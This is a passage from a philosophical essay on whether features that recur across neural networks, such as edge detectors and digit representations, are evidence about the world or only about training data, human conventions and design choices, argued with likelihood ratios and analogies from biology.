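Engineers work in a somewhat similar way. As Simon and colleagues note, people still train networks with methods discovered largely by trial and error, and theory has little part in everyday practice. So the reply has some force, but it changes what we are counting. The evidence is now that researchers kept the design, and its likelihood ratio is

P(design kept | H) / P(design kept | not H)

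If researchers would keep such a design with probability 0.6 in a world with the structure and 0.2 in a world without it, the likelihood ratio is 3, which is higher than the sceptic's 1. We can count this evidence only once because every network built to the design shares the same history, so the ratio is still 3 after a thousand such networks.

AlexNet became famous because it classified ImageNet photographs so well, and Li and colleagues then trained their four networks on ImageNet. The design's success and the trained networks' features both come from the same photographs, so we should not count them as separate evidence about the world beyond those photographs.

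A further objection is that designs survive for reasons unrelated to the data. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Suppose half of all design decisions depend only on hardware, and in those cases researchers keep a design with probability 0.4 whether or not the structure exists. The probability of keeping our design then falls from 0.6 to 0.5 with the structure and rises from 0.2 to 0.3 without it, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.7.

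Hardware probably affected which language models we have now. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips, while an LSTM has to process them in order. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the transformer learned readable last digits and the standard LSTM did not. If chips had favoured the LSTM, a survey of today's language models might have found no readable digits, and researchers might have taken the models' agreement as a fact about language.

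Networks could also look alike because researchers use the same methods. Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena appeared more often as the field scaled up and converged on best practices. They count these phenomena as evidence that a general theory of deep learning is possible, and the phenomena could well help in building a theory of how current networks learn. But if practices became uniform first, that uniformity may have caused some of the universality.

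Selection also acts on whole designs, so a particular part may survive without having been useful. Animal eyes share both rhodopsin, the pigment in light-sensitive cells, and the gene *Pax-6*. Powell and Mariscal describe rhodopsin as optimized to respond to individual quanta of light. Animals have presumably kept it because of how light behaves, so its survival is some evidence about light. By contrast, they say that the function of *Pax-6* doesn't require that particular gene, and that it survives because selection rarely changes the early steps of development.

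Each part of an architecture needs the same examination. The shared filters of convolutional networks are probably more like rhodopsin, since objects can appear anywhere in a photograph. Researchers could check this by training networks on photographs after shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way. The photographs would keep their information, but neighbouring pixels would no longer come from neighbouring parts of the scene. If the filters have survived because they fit the layout of pictures, they should lose their advantage. If they keep it, their success would have another explanation, perhaps that they need little computation.

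Even a part that passes this test fits only the conditions in which people selected it. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving object behaves in a way that suited a pond full of flies. Its behavior is evidence about ponds, but it doesn't show that small dark moving objects are a natural category. Similarly, an architecture that suits photographs is evidence about photographs, and how far that evidence extends to other things depends on what they have in common with photographs.

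### What the feature is evidence of

A network has contact with the world only through its training data, so a shared feature is primarily evidence about the statistics of those data. Those statistics may come from human conventions or from structure that would exist without any minds. Agreement between networks can therefore be strong evidence for a claim about the data but no evidence for a claim about what produced them. As Stegenga and Menon stress, conditional independence is always relative to a hypothesis.

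The spikes that Fu and colleagues found at periods 2, 5 and 10 are good evidence that round numbers are used differently in the text, but no evidence that quantities themselves come in tens. People who write in base ten would produce the spikes whatever quantities were like, so the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis about quantities is 1. The base-15 models confirmed that the spikes reflect the text and the convention behind it.

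Evenness is a more difficult case, because whether a quantity is even doesn't depend on human conventions such as notation. In the 300-million-parameter transformer, a linear probe distinguished even numbers from odd ones with a κ of 96.1. But divisibility by 3 doesn't depend on human conventions either, and κ for remainders after division by 3 was near zero in the same model.

The difference probably comes from base ten. People round to tens and fives, and a number's last digit shows whether it is even but not whether it is divisible by 3. So the model represents a real property of numbers, but it and similar models represent that property rather than an equally real one largely because of how people write numbers. If we used agreement among such models to decide which properties of numbers are most basic, our answer would depend on our use of base ten.

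The circle of months also reflects both human convention and a natural cycle. The seasons would recur each year without us, but the Earth's orbit doesn't require a year of twelve months. If two models arrange the months in a circle, both circles may reflect the orbit, while the number of points on them reflects the calendar.

The star positions that Storan and colleagues recovered from old astronomy books depend less on human convention, but the books describe the sky as seen from Earth, where stars that look close together can be at very different distances. A model could learn every angle in such books correctly and still lack the distances needed to work out how the stars are arranged in space.

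Edge detectors probably support a conclusion about the world itself. Photographs contain sharp edges largely because opaque objects block the light from whatever is behind them, and they do so whether or not anyone photographs them. We know this from physics, not from the agreement between networks. From that agreement alone, we could conclude only that the training images contain edges.

Even for edges, the conclusion doesn't extend to every detail. Suppose networks turned out to have more detectors for horizontal and vertical edges than for slanting ones. The existence of edge detectors would still reflect how light and objects behave, but the proportions might arise because photographers usually hold the camera level and take many pictures of buildings.

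### Realism about features

Calling a feature real can mean that it is a genuine part of the network or that it corresponds to a kind of thing in the world. Recurrence is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second. A feature that appears in run after run is unlikely to be an accident of one run, and researchers can test whether it affects the output by removing it. Mesosomes were reliable in a similar way. A biologist in 1965 could have correctly predicted that the next bacterial sample prepared like the others would contain mesosomes, but would have been wrong to conclude that living bacteria have them.

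Stegenga and Menon describe "a wide gulf" between showing that agreement raises the probability of something and being entitled to realism about it. They think this gulf remains even when the evidence meets their condition of independence. This is partly because the claim that a particular feature marks a natural kind may begin with low odds, since there are many ways to divide the world into kinds. If the odds are 1 to 100, five independent architectures with a combined likelihood ratio of 25 raise them to only 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

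A regularity can also be reliable but narrow. In Powell and Mariscal's view, a regularity applies only as widely as its most restrictive condition allows. Flowers with shapes specialized for beetle pollination have evolved more than 20 times, but like ant mimicry they depend on another animal. Powell and Mariscal allow that a rule predicting such flowers wherever there are beetles might count as a law on a loose definition. Vessels that carry water evolved far fewer times, but the physics of moving water is the same everywhere, so we could expect such vessels on other planets too.

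The rule "Transformers that learn from base-ten text develop readable last digits" resembles the rule about beetles. It may hold for thousands of models, and it would be useful to anyone who studies them, but it depends on a particular family of designs and a particular way of writing numbers. We would learn from it that transformers trained on our text are a stable kind of learner, with parts we can expect to find again, but not that numbers with the same last digit are a natural kind.

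For many purposes, it is enough that features recur across learners of one stable kind. The "periodic table" of visual features that Olah and colleagues hoped for would save researchers much work even if it described only convolutional networks trained on photographs, and not the visible world itself. Bosch and colleagues, who would judge a representation by its usefulness to the system that has it, have little reason to demand that it also match the world.

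A realist who takes shared features as evidence about the world has to rule out more than a shared architecture, because the features may also come from how images are formed. For example, some units detect a boundary between fine and smooth texture. In a photograph with a blurred background, such a boundary often marks the outline of the subject. The outline belongs to the scene, but the blur comes from the lens, so the unit can respond to a smoothness that the objects themselves don't have. Eyes with lenses blur the background too. A feature like this could recur in every network that learns from photographs and every animal with a camera eye, across very different architectures, and still correspond to a property of images formed by lenses rather than a kind of thing in the scene.
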